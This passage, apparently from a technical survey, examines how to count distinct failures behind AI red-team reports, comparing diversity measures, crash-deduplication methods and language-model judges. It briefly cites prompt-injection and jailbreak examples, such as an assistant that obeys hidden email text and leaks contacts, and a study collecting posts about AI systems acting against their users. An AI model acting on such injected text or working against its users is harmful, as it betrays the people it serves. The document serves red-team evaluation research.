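| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1/3 | 2.75 | 3.7 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4 |
| 0.55 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 7.6 |

Magnitude reaches 7.6 for four reports and would grow without limit as the similarity approached 0.577. Emmerich and colleagues show that the effect of changing the similarity between two reports depends on the product of their weights. More similarity lowers the magnitude when both weights are positive and raises it when one is negative.

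Solow and Polasky knew that greater distances do not always raise their measure. According to Emmerich and colleagues, Solow and Polasky conjectured that this problem disappears if the similarities are $e^{-d}$ for distances $d$ that obey the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The bridging report breaks this rule. Because its similarity to both A and B is 0.5, the rule requires A and B to have a similarity of at least $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. Raising the similarities among the first three reports to 0.25 gives the bridging report a weight of exactly 0, and the magnitude is 2 with or without it. But neither cosine similarities nor a judge's scores have to obey the triangle inequality, so anyone who uses magnitude on reports should check for negative weights first.

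### Weights that share out importance

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, start from a different problem. An AI benchmark often averages a model's scores over many tasks, and several near-identical tasks can tilt the average toward models that happen to do well on them. Berriaud and Wattenhofer look for weights that resist this even if someone adds near-copies ("clones") on purpose. In terms of reports, their axioms are:

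- Positivity: every report has a weight above 0.
- Symmetry: if swapping some reports leaves the pattern of distances unchanged, those reports have equal weights.
- Fairness among near-clones: reports that are very close together have nearly equal weights.
- Continuity: moving the reports slightly, without adding or removing any, changes each weight only slightly.
- Locality: adding a near-clone of one report hardly changes the weights of reports that are far from it.

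A stronger axiom, class continuity, requires a cluster of near-clones to have almost the same total weight as the single report they would merge into. Berriaud and Wattenhofer rejected it because it conflicts with fairness, and they prove the conflict with a four-point example.

Suppose a point O is far from three others, U, V and W, which are very close together. If U, V and W merged into one point, that point and O would each weigh 1/2 by symmetry. Now suppose V and W are much closer to each other than either is to U. Under class continuity, V and W count almost as one point, so U and the V-W pair split the cluster's 1/2 equally, giving U 1/4 and V and W 1/8 each. If U, V and W form an equilateral triangle instead, symmetry gives each of them 1/6. As the cluster shrinks, the two arrangements become almost identical, yet U weighs 1/4 in one and 1/6 in the other. In the first arrangement,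 U also keeps twice the weight of V however close together they are, which breaks fairness.

The conflict matters for red-team reports because clusters often contain smaller clusters. A developer may want two failures with similar descriptions to have equal shares, however many reports each has. Class continuity would give them equal shares, but it requires unequal weights for reports that look almost the same.

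To satisfy the weaker axioms, Berriaud and Wattenhofer draw a ball of radius $r$ around each report in ordinary Euclidean space. Every point inside at least one ball has one vote, which it splits equally among all the reports within distance $r$. A report's weight is its share of the total vote:

$$g_r(x)=\frac{1}{\text{vol}(B)}\int_{B_r(x)}\frac{dz}{\text{number of reports within } r \text{ of } z},$$

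where $B_r(x)$ is the ball around report $x$ and $B$ is the region that all the balls cover together. Exact calculation could involve up to $2^n$ separate regions for $n$ reports, so they estimate the weights by sampling random points.

Near-duplicates reduce a distinct failure's weight less under this rule than under the order-0 rule. If sixty reports are nearly identical, a neighboring report loses most of the votes in the region where its ball overlaps theirs, but it keeps the votes in the rest of its ball. Adding sixty more copies would reduce its weight almost no further, whereas under the order-0 rule its weight would keep falling toward 0.

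Text embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, however, and balls in such spaces barely overlap. With 384-dimensional embeddings scaled to length 1, unrelated reports with a cosine similarity of 0 are 1.41 apart, so a radius of 0.7 keeps their balls separate. At that radius, two near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.95 share less than 0.001% of their balls' volume, so the rule leaves each with essentially its full weight. A larger radius would create more overlap, but unrelated reports would then start to share votes too.

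The weights also always sum to 1, so they don't give a count by themselves. By symmetry, ten copies of one report weigh 0.1 each, and so do ten reports that are all equally unlike each other. A developer can use the weights to correct an average, such as a mean severity rating, but not to determine whether there is one failure or ten.

The same is true of *Spectral Ratings* (Kaisers, Gemp and colleagues, 2026), another rule for benchmarks. It weights each prompt by its statistical leverage, which is low when many other prompts point in the same direction. In the paper's example, a specialist model scores 1 on one of three prompts and 0 on the others, while a generalist scores 0.1 on the specialist's prompt and 0.8 on the other two. The generalist has the higher average, 0.57 against 0.33. If someone adds two copies of the specialist's prompt, the generalist's plain average falls to 0.38 and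 the specialist's rises to 0.60. With leverage weights, the three copies share the weight of one prompt, so the generalist still ranks first.

### Which rules meet the basic axioms?

*Measuring Diversity: Axioms and Challenges* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2025) proposes three properties that any measure of diversity should have when the number of items is fixed. Monotonicity requires the value to rise when some items move further apart and none move closer together. Uniqueness requires it to rise when an item unlike any already in the set replaces an exact duplicate. Continuity requires small changes in distance to produce only small changes in the value. None of the 14 existing measures the paper checked has all three properties.

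| Measure | Monotonicity | Uniqueness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pairwise distance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Share of items that are unique | No | Yes | No |
| Largest set of items further apart than a threshold | No | No | No |
| Vendi Score | No | No | Yes |
| Leinster-Cobbold index | Yes | No | Yes |

The bridging report shows how the Leinster-Cobbold index fails uniqueness. The order-0 number is 2.4 with that report, but would have been 3 if the model had instead written a word-for-word copy of one of the first three reports. In Mironov and Prokhorenkova's example, three points lie on a circle and the middle one moves to coincide with a neighbor. This should lower diversity, but the order-0 number rises from 1.58 to 1.84.

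They also prove that under uniqueness and continuity, the value of a set cannot depend on which of its items has the copies. The order-0 number does depend on this, because extra copies lower the weights of only the reports that resemble them.

The Vendi Score fails monotonicity as well. Mironov and Prokhorenkova show that moving one of three points away from the other two can lower the score from 1.941 to 1.916. Two of the points in that example have a negative cosine similarity because they are more than a right angle apart, but the failure also occurs when all similarities are between 0 and 1. In the bridging example, raising the similarity between two of the first three reports from 0 to 0.1 raises the Vendi Score from 3.20 to 3.22.

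Magnitude was not among the 14. Sources disagree about whether MagArea, which averages magnitude over a range of distance scales, is monotone. *PLDiv* (2026) lists it as monotone, but Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026) write in *Geometric Kernel Diversity* that MagArea's inventors did not prove this in full generality and considered only a weaker form of the property, in which the value may also stay the same.

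Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed two measures that satisfy all three axioms, but both are NP-hard, so no known method computes them quickly for large sets. They left open whether a practical measure could satisfy all three. In October 2026 Ban and colleagues gave a partial answer for items that are points in Euclidean space, as embeddings are. They place a smooth mound of volume 1 over each point and calculate the total volume the mounds cover, counting overlaps once. An exact copy adds nothing, and any new point adds between 0 and 1, so the bridging report could never lower the count. They can compute the measure exactly in up to three dimensions and approximate it quickly in more. It is still unknown whether a practical measure exists for distances in general.

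Meeting the axioms does not make this measure good at discounting near-duplicates, though. For two points at distance $r$ it equals

$$1+\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+4\sigma^2}},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the width of the mounds. Suppose a developer chooses $\sigma$ so that two unrelated reports, with a cosine similarity of 0, count as 1.9. Two near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.95 then count as 1.42, compared with 1.03 under the order-0 rule. Wider mounds would bring that down, but they would also merge the unrelated reports. The axioms say which way a count should move, and they leave open how far.

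### How the measures perform on text

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They built series of five datasets, with 10,000 items in each dataset. Each series varied only the number of groups (from 10 to 50), how evenly the items were spread across the groups, or how different the groups were from each other. One version used simulated points and the other used Wikipedia sentences grouped by topic. They then scored how well each measure ranked the five datasets, with 1 for a perfect ranking.

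Six measures averaged at least 0.9 on all three tests with little variation between runs on simulated points, but none did on Wikipedia sentences. Graph Entropy, which measures how evenly each item's distances to the others are distributed, did best overall and averaged 0.88 on the sentences. The Vendi Score averaged 0.77 on them, and Su and colleagues recommend it as the second choice when no single aspect of diversity matters most. They advise against mean pairwise distance, the most common measure in earlier work on text.

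They did not test the Leinster-Cobbold index under its own name, but one of their measures, DCScore, is the order-0 number in another form. It treats each item as its own class and adds up the probabilities that a classifier would assign each item to itself. With cosine similarities $c_{ij}$ and a sensitivity setting $\tau$, this is

$$\sum_i\frac{e^{c_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{c_{ij}/\tau}}=\sum_i\frac{1}{\sum_j e^{-(1-c_{ij})/\tau}},$$

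since $c_{ii}=1$. The right-hand side is the sum of neighbour-discounted weights for $Z_{ij}=e^{-(1-c_{ij})/\tau}$. DCScore was one of the six that did well on simulated points. On the sentences it averaged no more than 0.77, because the Vendi Score was the best of the group of measures to which Su and colleagues assign it.

These results only show how well each measure ranks datasets. A measure that gave 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 for datasets with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 topics would get a perfect score. Graph Entropy, which did best, is not an effective number, and its value grows with the number of items, so a developer cannot use it to count the failures in a set of reports. It could still help to compare two red-team models that wrote the same number of reports.

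The choice of embedding also mattered. With two other embedding models built to capture meaning, most of the findings held, but individual measures sometimes did much better or worse. With a model built to capture writing style, the measures could no longer detect differences in topic.

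## Do reports that look alike come from the same failure?

Reports that look alike often come from different failures, and reports of the same failure often look quite different. Every discounting rule takes its similarity matrix as given, so both kinds of mismatch cause errors in the count.

Suppose a model writes $m$ reports on each of two failures. Reports of the same failure have a similarity of $s$, and reports of different failures have a similarity of $t$. Every report then has a similarity sum of $1+(m-1)s+mt$, so for large $m$ the order-0 effective number is

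$$\frac{2m}{1+(m-1)s+mt}\approx\frac{2}{s+t}.$$

If the scores match the causes perfectly, $s$ is 1, $t$ is 0 and the count is 2. If the model varies its wording so much that $s$ falls to 0.5 while $t$ is 0.1, the count is 3.3. If a shared template raises $t$ to 0.7 while $s$ is 0.9, the count is 1.25.

The count is also 2 when $s$ and $t$ are both 0.5, even though those scores contain no information about which reports belong together. A correct total is therefore weak evidence of a good similarity matrix. Testing the matrix properly requires reports with known causes.

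### One fix, one failure

Someone has to establish the causes without relying on how the reports look. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) did this for software crashes with an experiment based on the rule that each distinct failure needs its own fix. If an input crashes a program before a fix but not after it, the input belongs to the bug that the fix repaired. Two inputs belong to the same bug if the same fix stops both crashes, provided that the fix repairs only one bug.

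Checking that condition takes judgment. Klees and colleagues read every code change that had stopped a crash and found that one of them imported a whole batch of changes from another version of the program. They split it into five fixes, which brought their total to nine bugs. If they had counted it as one fix, the same crashes would have come to five bugs.

*PROBE* (2026), which compares the bugs that coding agents find with the bugs that maintainers fix, uses a stricter rule. It removes duplicates from its list of past bugs with a language-model judge, which may merge two records only if they describe the same flaw. Two different flaws in one function stay separate, even if a programmer could remove both by rewriting the function.

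The number of failures can also depend on which fix someone has in mind. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026), AI models searched the code of a program that forwards requests to AI providers. In one finding, an attacker could make the program send its credentials to a server the attacker chose. An old route skipped the address check, the check covered only one spelling of a setting, and the program followed redirects automatically. The write-up traces all of this to one root cause, the lack of a single check on the final address before the request goes out. A developer who fixed the route, the spelling and the redirects separately could reasonably count three failures.

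### Where the scores come from

The cheapest score is the share of words that two texts have in common. *PersonaTeaming* (2025), a study of automated red teaming, uses a version called Self-BLEU to measure how varied a set of attack prompts is. Shared words are a poor guide to causes, as three invented report titles show:

- Assistant obeys hidden email text and leaks contacts
- Stranger's message makes the agent send out an address book
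- Assistant obeys spoofed email sender and leaks contacts

The hidden-text title and the stranger's-message title could easily describe the same failure, but they share no words. The spoofed-sender title shares six of its eight words with the hidden-text title, but the failure it describes has a different cause: the assistant doesn't check who sent the email.

Reports can contain identical text and still describe different failures. Each bug record in *PROBE* includes a code excerpt that expands to the whole surrounding function, so two defects in one function can have the same excerpt. *PROBE* instructs its judge not to treat this as evidence of duplication. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) had a similar problem with keywords because two of its six target bugs were in the same file. Its automatic grader could not reliably identify which bug a model had found, so the researchers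 graded the attempts by hand.

Embeddings would probably match "contacts" with "address book", but they still reflect a report's subject more than the cause of the failure. *GraftyVul* (2026), which generates vulnerable programs for testing, computes Vendi Scores from embeddings of vulnerability summaries. An older dataset, ARVO, scored as more diverse than GraftyVul's own, although ARVO concentrates on memory errors in C and C++ programs. ARVO's bugs may well need separate fixes, so its score could be reasonable as a count of bugs, but it does not measure how many kinds of bug there are.

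Category labels avoid the problem of wording, but their usefulness depends on how well the categories are chosen. None of the labels that He and colleagues use in ASPIRE records why the agent obeyed.

A finer approach gives each item several labels and compares the sets. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes each jailbreak by the techniques that compose it. It removes any technique that every jailbreak uses, then divides the number of techniques two jailbreaks share by the number that appear in either. For example, suppose one jailbreak combines role-play, encoding and translation, and another combines role-play, encoding and flattery. If all the jailbreaks use role-play, these two have a similarity of 1/3. With similarities $\rho_{uv}$ and a weight $w_v$ for each jailbreak, the leaderboard then computes

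$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_v w_v\big)^2}{\sum_{u,v}w_u\,\rho_{uv}\,w_v}.$$

This is the Leinster-Cobbold index of order 2, with each jailbreak's share of the total weight as its abundance. So red teamers already use a similarity-sensitive effective number, which they call an effective sample size. But it counts attacks, and two jailbreaks that share no technique may still exploit the same weakness.

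People can also label the causes by hand. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026) tests compilers for machine-learning programs. One author grouped the crash reports by root cause, and another checked the groups. For the compiler PyTorch Inductor, 49 reports came from three defects. The order-2 effective number calculated from the paper's figures is 1.5, because most of the reports described the same defect.

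Software failures can also be compared by the record of what the program did before it failed. *Igor* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) shows that this record can make one bug look like several, or several look like one. In one example, a bad pointer in the programming language PHP can crash the program at three different places, depending on the format of the data. In another, two separate bugs crash at a call to the same copying function. Its method reduces these errors by altering each crashing input to reach the crash by as short a path as possible, then comparing the paths. In the paper's own test, the method sorted 254,000 crashing inputs from 39 bugs into 48 groups.

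The history of the code can also help identify reports of the same bug. A method called bisection searches past versions of a program for the change that made a failure appear. *On the Feasibility of Deduplicating Compiler Bugs with Bisection* (2025) finds this promising, but bisection can still trace one bug to several changes. Sometimes the change only allowed a particular test to reach a bug that was already there.

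### Crashes with known causes

The largest tests of these methods come from fuzzing, in which software feeds a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs and records those that crash it. Klees and colleagues fuzzed an old version of cxxfilt, a small program that decodes names in compiled C++ code, and collected 57,142 crashing inputs. They then ran every input on 812 later versions of the program. Nine fixes eliminated all but about a hundred of the crashes.

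The fuzzer had labeled all those inputs "unique" because each took a slightly different path through the code. Klees and colleagues also tested a common alternative, the stack hash. When a program crashes, its call stack lists the functions it was running. A stack hash is a short code computed from the most recent entries in that list, here the latest three, so two crashes get the same hash if those entries match. The table shows six of the nine bugs.

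| Bug | Crashing inputs | Different stack hashes | Hashes that other crashes also had |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 19 |
| E | 12,118 | 15 | 11 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 232 | 15 | 14 |
| I | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The method worked perfectly for bug H, whose 568 inputs all had the same hash. But bug B produced 362 hashes and would have looked like 362 bugs. Altogether, Klees and colleagues counted 595 hashes for nine bugs.

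A similarity-sensitive index would not have helped. If two crashes have a similarity of 1 when their hashes match and 0 otherwise, the order-0 effective number is the number of different hashes. Of these, 495 each belonged to only one of the nine bugs, so the index would have been at least 55 times too high.

The same hashes also hid bugs. Only two inputs triggered bug G, and their hashes matched those of crashes from other bugs, so keeping one crash per hash could have discarded both. About 16% of hashes had this problem. In five cases, a bug had produced just one crash, and its hash matched another bug's.

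A stricter comparison merges fewer unrelated reports but splits more reports of the same failure, and a looser one does the reverse. Klees and colleagues give a short program in which comparing three stack entries correctly groups two crashes caused by the same bug. Comparing five entries splits them, and comparing two could merge them with crashes from a different bug. A developer who did not already know the cause could not tell which setting was right.

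*An In-depth Analysis of Duplicated Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Mu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) examines a much larger program. Google's syzbot fuzzes the Linux kernel continuously and files crashes under a title that combines the type of crash and the function where it happened. Mu and colleagues collected 2,526 of these reports, covering 3.24 million crashes that developers had since fixed. The kernel project requires a separate patch for each bug, so they used the patches to identify duplicates. They found that 47.1% of the reports shared a bug with at least one other report, and that one bug had 45 different titles. The 2,526 reports described 1,686 bugs, so syzbot's count was 50% too high.

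Five kernel experts then spent about 2,400 hours on a sample of 375 duplicated reports, which came from 120 bugs. That is about three reports per bug, but the ratio doesn't apply to kernel reports in general because the sample contained only duplicates and favored severe and varied crashes.

Of the 109 bugs the experts could reproduce, 55 looked different because different inputs reached the same faulty code by different routes. The other reasons were the timing of parallel tasks, the state of the memory, the kernel version, the error-detection tools in use, and the compiler merging small functions into larger ones. Different inputs are also the most likely reason one weakness in an AI model would look like many, because a red-team model constantly varies its prompts.

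Mu and colleagues left out the opposite error, in which one title covers several bugs, because syzbot corrects it over time. After developers fix one of the bugs, syzbot keeps running and soon reports the others again. A single batch of red-team reports isn't corrected this way unless the developer runs the red-team model again after each fix.

A frequent bug can also hide a rare one from people who sort crashes by hand. In *FirmReBugger*, Duong, Chesser and colleagues (2026) re-examined crashes in the built-in software of a radio-controlled door lock. Earlier researchers had reported two bugs, but they found a third, which evaluations of five other fuzzers on the same software had also missed. Duong and colleagues think this bug was hidden by about 1,600 crashes from another that was easily triggered.

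### Embeddings against older methods

*GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2026) tested whether embeddings can do better. For each crash, GPTrace embeds the full call stack, a shortened version without function arguments, and the report of an error-detection tool. It scales the three embeddings to the same length, adds them, and groups crashes whose sums are close together. The test covered about 325,000 crashes from 50 known bugs in 14 programs.

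A bug's overcount is the number of extra groups that contain its crashes. Its undercount is the number of other bugs that share a group with it. The table shows the average of each and the total number of groups for the 50 bugs.

| Method | What it compares | Mean overcount | Mean undercount | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTrace | Embeddings of stacks and error reports | 0.8 | 0.7 | 75 |
| Crashwalk | Stack hashes | 24.9 | 0.5 | 1,213 |
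| DeFault | Sections of code linked to crashing | 0.6 | 4.1 | 28 |
| Igor | Shortened execution paths | 0.6 | 2.5 | 40 |

GPTrace has the best balance by a wide margin. It removes nearly all of Crashwalk's surplus groups and merges only slightly more bugs. DeFault and Igor rarely split a bug, but they often lump several together. (Herter and colleagues had to write their own version of DeFault, since its code is not public.)

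The total number of groups can be close to the number of bugs even when the grouping is wrong, because splitting some bugs partly offsets merging others. Igor's 40 groups are closer to 50 than GPTrace's 75, but Igor makes both errors. GPTrace has the same problem on a smaller scale. For a program called tiffcp, it formed six groups for six bugs, yet about 15% of the crashes were in a group where another bug was more common.

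GPTrace did worst on the program xmllint, which has eight bugs. It formed 22 groups with an embedding model from OpenAI, but put every crash in a single group with either of two other embedding models. That single group scored 79% for purity, the share of crashes that belong to the most common bug in their group, because one bug had caused 79% of the crashes. A developer who looked only at purity could miss the other seven bugs.

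When several groupings look about equally good, GPTrace picks the one with the fewest groups. Herter and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that an overlooked bug will probably turn up again in the next round of fuzzing, a safeguard syzbot also provides.

These results probably overstate how well embeddings would work on red-team reports. GPTrace compares evidence that a machine recorded at the moment of the crash. A red-team report contains a model's account of what went wrong, which may be mistaken, vague or written to fit a template.

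### When AI models write the reports

Galea Curmi and Wilde ran 24 combinations of AI model and agent software twice over the same code. After removing duplicates, they had 265 distinct security failures and 511 other defects. They describe matching reports to causes as the hardest part of scaling up the study. Models often described the same cause in different words or placed it at different locations in the code, and some reports combined several causes.

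A review of findings that the models had made and then rejected shows how easily a duplicate can pass for a new failure. After later checks, 84 groups of these findings still looked real and new. Comparing them with the full list of known failures, using the one-fix rule, left only 27 new failures. The rest repeated failures already on the list.

A report's neighbour-discounted weight never exceeds 1, so a report that describes two failures cannot count as two, however accurate the similarity matrix is. Galea Curmi and Wilde therefore split reports that combine several causes into single claims before matching them.

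Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, tested call stacks and language-model judges on 48 reports that five AI models wrote about ten defects Microsoft had already patched. Seven of the ten defects produced more than one call stack, even after the researchers removed irrelevant differences. Grouping the reports by call stack gave 20 groups. For one defect in a file-system driver, five reports had four different stacks.

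The judges did much better. Each judge read a report's explanation of the cause and the call stacks from repeated crashes, then merged two reports if one minimal fix would stop both failures. All three judges recognized all 48 duplicates in each of three attempts.

But every report in that test was a duplicate. A judge that answered "duplicate" every time would also have scored 100%, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test distinct defects with similar crashes. People reviewed the judge's verdicts in the main experiments, which provides a partial check. In a comparison of seven models, the reviewers reversed none of 27 merges and added one that the judge had missed. In experiments with different analysis tools, they reversed seven of 70 merges and added seven. Those corrections would have barely changed the total, although 14 decisions about individual reports were wrong.

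In the same study, when a model spent a single long session on a program, about 10% of its valid reports repeated an earlier report from that session. Repetition was much more common between separate sessions. Across 11 runs of GPT-6 Sol with various tools, 324 findings of bugs that still affected a newer version of Windows came from 125 defects.

Two other studies checked judges on a related task, comparing a report with a known answer. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two doctoral students in security reviewed 50 findings without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with them on 48 and wrongly rejected two real matches. A check of every match the judge accepted across the whole study found one mistake. In *Beyond True or False* (2026), two authors checked 400 of GPT-5's verdicts on AI-written vulnerability reports. GPT-5 was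 wrong in 9.0% of the cases it called a mismatch and 1.5% of those it called a match.

Both judges were more likely to miss a match than to report a false one. Deduplication based on their judgments would leave some duplicates in the count but discard few distinct failures.

The error rates may not hold for a similarity matrix, though, because the judge compares every report with every other, and nearly all of those pairs are unrelated. If it wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs, a report with no true duplicates in a set of 300 would gain about three false matches, and its weight would fall from 1 to about 0.25.

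### From crashes to the behavior of AI models

No published study appears to have tested similarity-based weights on red-team reports with known causes. The AI Security Leaderboard applies such weights to attacks, and Kim and colleagues test judges on AI-written reports of ordinary software bugs. Neither shows whether a weighted count of reports would match the number of distinct failures in an AI model's behavior.

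The closest comparison is a medical study, *One note in three* (2026), which examines three AI scribes, programs that write up medical consultations. Its reviewers confirmed 618 findings of errors in 177 notes, but many findings described the same error. A language model then grouped two findings from the same note if one correction would resolve both, which left about 265 distinct errors. The reduction was much larger for some types of error than for others. For example, 11 findings about retracted devices came from two errors, while 93 about invented identities came from 49.

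The study also grouped the findings by the similarity of their embeddings. This gave 352 distinct errors at a cosine threshold of 0.80 and 529 at 0.90. These counts were 33% and 100% higher than the judge's, and the small change in threshold raised the count by half. The paper attributes the gap to rephrasings that the judge recognized and the embeddings missed. That is plausible, but the judge's count can't be taken as the correct answer, because it comes from one model that read each note once and was instructed to keep findings apart when unsure.

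The scribes also show that the one-fix rule gives different counts depending on what is being fixed. The study counts corrections to notes, and by that measure 44 findings of invented dates came from 20 errors. The company that makes the scribe might stop all 20 with a single change to the program, in which case the rule would count them as one failure.

Reports from the public about AI misbehavior are even harder to group by failure, because nobody can inspect the cause. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collects social media posts about AI systems that acted against their users' wishes. It removes duplicates from 895 reports by combining embeddings with labels for the product and the action, and it warns that the resulting count may be too high or too low. It also counts incidents, and a single weakness in a model could cause many of them.

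Software crashes do support some conclusions about red-team reports. One fault can look like hundreds, and a method can overcount and undercount faults in the same data. A few faults also tend to produce most of the reports, so a score averaged over all reports can look good even when rare faults go uncounted. These problems don't depend on the fault being in ordinary code, and they would probably be at least as bad in reports written in prose.

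The error rates may not carry over to AI models. A program either crashes or doesn't, but a judge usually has to decide whether a model's answer was harmful. A crash also leaves a call stack, while a chatbot's harmful answer comes with no comparable record of its cause. An agent's log of tool calls is somewhat closer. The same input can also make an AI model fail on one attempt and not on the next, although some software bugs are unreliable too. In Kim and colleagues' main experiment, a quarter of the confirmed bugs failed to crash Windows on at least one of four attempts.

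The biggest difference is in how failures are fixed. Klees and colleagues could apply one repair at a time and see which crashes stopped. A developer could do the same with the software around a model, for example by changing how an office assistant handles email text and then repeating every reported attack. But retraining the model doesn't let the developer make one repair at a time, so if 30 reported attacks stop working afterward, they may have had one cause or several.

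A direct test could avoid this difficulty by planting the faults. Some fuzzing benchmarks already insert bugs that print a distinctive message when triggered, so the cause of each crash is known. Researchers could take an AI agent with several independent safeguards, disable some of them, and have a model write red-team reports about the agent. They could then restore one safeguard at a time and repeat each attack, which would link most reports to a cause, and compare the effective number with the number of distinct causes. This test would cover failures in the agent's safeguards, but not weaknesses that the agent's underlying model acquired in training.

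## When does the weighting discard distinct failures?

Distinct failures lose weight when their reports resemble other reports for reasons unrelated to what caused the failures. This can affect a whole set when every report follows the same template and covers the same product. It can also affect a single rare failure whose report reads like the reports on a common one.

### A ceiling on the count

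Suppose a model writes $n$ reports on $n$ distinct failures, and any two of them have the same background similarity $s$. Each report then has a similarity sum of $1+(n-1)s$. Because all the sums are equal, every kind of average gives the same result, so the effective number at every order is

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)s}<\frac{1}{s}.$$

The limit of $1/s$ was useful for rewordings of one failure. Here it applies to failures that each need their own fix.

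| Distinct failures | $s=0.1$ | $s=0.3$ | $s=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.37 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.42 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.43 |
| Ceiling | 10 | 3.3 | 1.43 |

With a background of 0.3, a hundred distinct failures count as about 3.3, and finding 900 more would add less than 0.1.

The ceiling also holds when the similarities are unequal. If every pair of reports has a similarity of at least $s$, every report's ordinariness is at least $s$, so its reciprocal is at most $1/s$. The index is an average of those reciprocals, so it can't exceed $1/s$ at any order. In the study of Vienna images, where any two landmarks had a similarity of at least 0.2, no image generator could have scored above 5.

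The Vendi Score is much higher for the same hundred failures at $s=0.3$, about 45 at order 1 and 10 at order 2. The background adds one direction that all the reports share, with an eigenvalue of 0.307. The other 99 directions have eigenvalues of 0.007 each and together make up 69% of the total. At order 1, these many small shares raise the entropy, and the score has no ceiling, so it would reach about 230 for a thousand failures. At order 2, the score is 1 divided by the average *squared* similarity, so its ceiling is $1/s^2$, or 11.1, instead of $1/s$.

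That doesn't make the Vendi Score the better count, because it would also give 45 if all hundred reports described one failure in words varied enough that their pairwise similarity was only 0.3. Both measures use the same similarity matrix, which doesn't show whether the 0.3 comes from a shared template or a shared cause.

### The 100-report example with a background

The earlier example had 100 reports on 12 distinct failures, with a similarity of exactly 0 between unrelated reports. If that similarity rises to 0.2, the order-0 number falls from 10.1 to 2.0.

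| Reports | Distinct failures | Similarity sum | Weight of all | Weight without background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 on A | 1 | 66.45 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| 30 on B | 1 | 42.55 | 0.71 | 1.05 |
| 8 unlike any other | 8 | 20.8 | 0.38 | 8 |
| 2 in A's wording | 2 | 63.5 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Total | 12 | | 2.0 | 10.1 |

Nearly all of the loss falls on the eight unusual reports. A report on A already had a sum of 58.85, so the background raises that sum by only 13%. An unusual report had a sum of 1, which the background makes about 21 times larger. The index was supposed to protect these eight failures, but together they now count as less than half of one failure. If the model found another unusual failure, the total would rise by only 0.04.

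The order of the weights is more reliable than the count. Each unusual report still weighs 0.048, twice as much as a report on B and three times as much as one on A, so a team that read from highest weight to lowest would still start with the eight unusual reports. Magnitude is also less affected than the count. It totals 3.6 here, and the unusual reports contribute 2.8 of that.

### How much background do real texts have?

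A fixed template can make texts look almost identical. In *PHANTOM*, Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026) published 47,524 attacks on vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Of these, 13,283 are of a type called MML, which hides the harmful request in a distorted image and adds a standard text prompt that tells the model how to recover it. The researchers left MML out when they checked the dataset for redundant prompts, because the shared template would have given similarity scores of about 100%. Scored on their text alone, the MML attacks would have an effective number of about 1, although their hidden requests cover many different harmful goals.

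Red-team reports usually have a template too, with standard headings, a severity rating and a paragraph of advice. They also share an author and a subject, and the evidence suggests that the subject matters far more. That evidence comes from a dispute over *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which argued that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests and treated a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues measured how similar answers are when they share no ideas.

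| Pairs of answers | Median cosine | Ceiling if all pairs were like this |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests, different models | 0.109 | 9.2 |
| Different requests, same model | 0.111 | 9.0 |
| Same request, different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 | 1.4 |

Having the same author raised the similarity by 0.002, while answering the same request raised it by about 0.6, even when one answer compared time to a river and the other to a thief. The 0.6 figure depended on whether a language model or a clustering program decided which ideas were different. With the language model's labels, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.81 across requests. Schaeffer and colleagues could not rule out that a model's style also raises the similarity when the topic is the same.

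Hundreds of reports from one red-team model are probably closer to the bottom row, since they all respond to the same instruction about the same product. Reports contain more specific detail than metaphors, so their background may be well below 0.7, but even a background of 0.33 would limit the count to 3.

Raw cosines at this level can hardly tell a narrow set from a varied one. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors on each of 12 topics, and their published averages convert to order-2 effective numbers of 1.4 to 1.8. For "time" and "nature" the values are 1.43 and 1.67. A language model that labeled the ideas in samples of these metaphors found an effective number of 1.6 ideas for "time" and 4.9 for "nature". (The idea counts are of order 1, which tends to give higher values, but that would not explain why one gap is threefold and the other 17%.)

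Authorship affects measured similarity when the embedding measures style. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) compared 826 essays by people with 826 by language models on the same topics in *emb-diversity*. The average distance in meaning was almost the same, at 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models, but the average distance in style was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models. An embedding that picks up style would therefore make machine-written reports look much more alike than their content is.

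The choice of embedding model can affect the result more than the texts do. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) reports the average cosine of random pairs of Reddit comments under three models. It was 0.111 with mpnet, 0.520 with BGE and 0.924 with DeBERTa, which was not trained to compare sentences. These averages give order-2 effective numbers of about 9.0, 1.9 and 1.1 for any large set of such comments.

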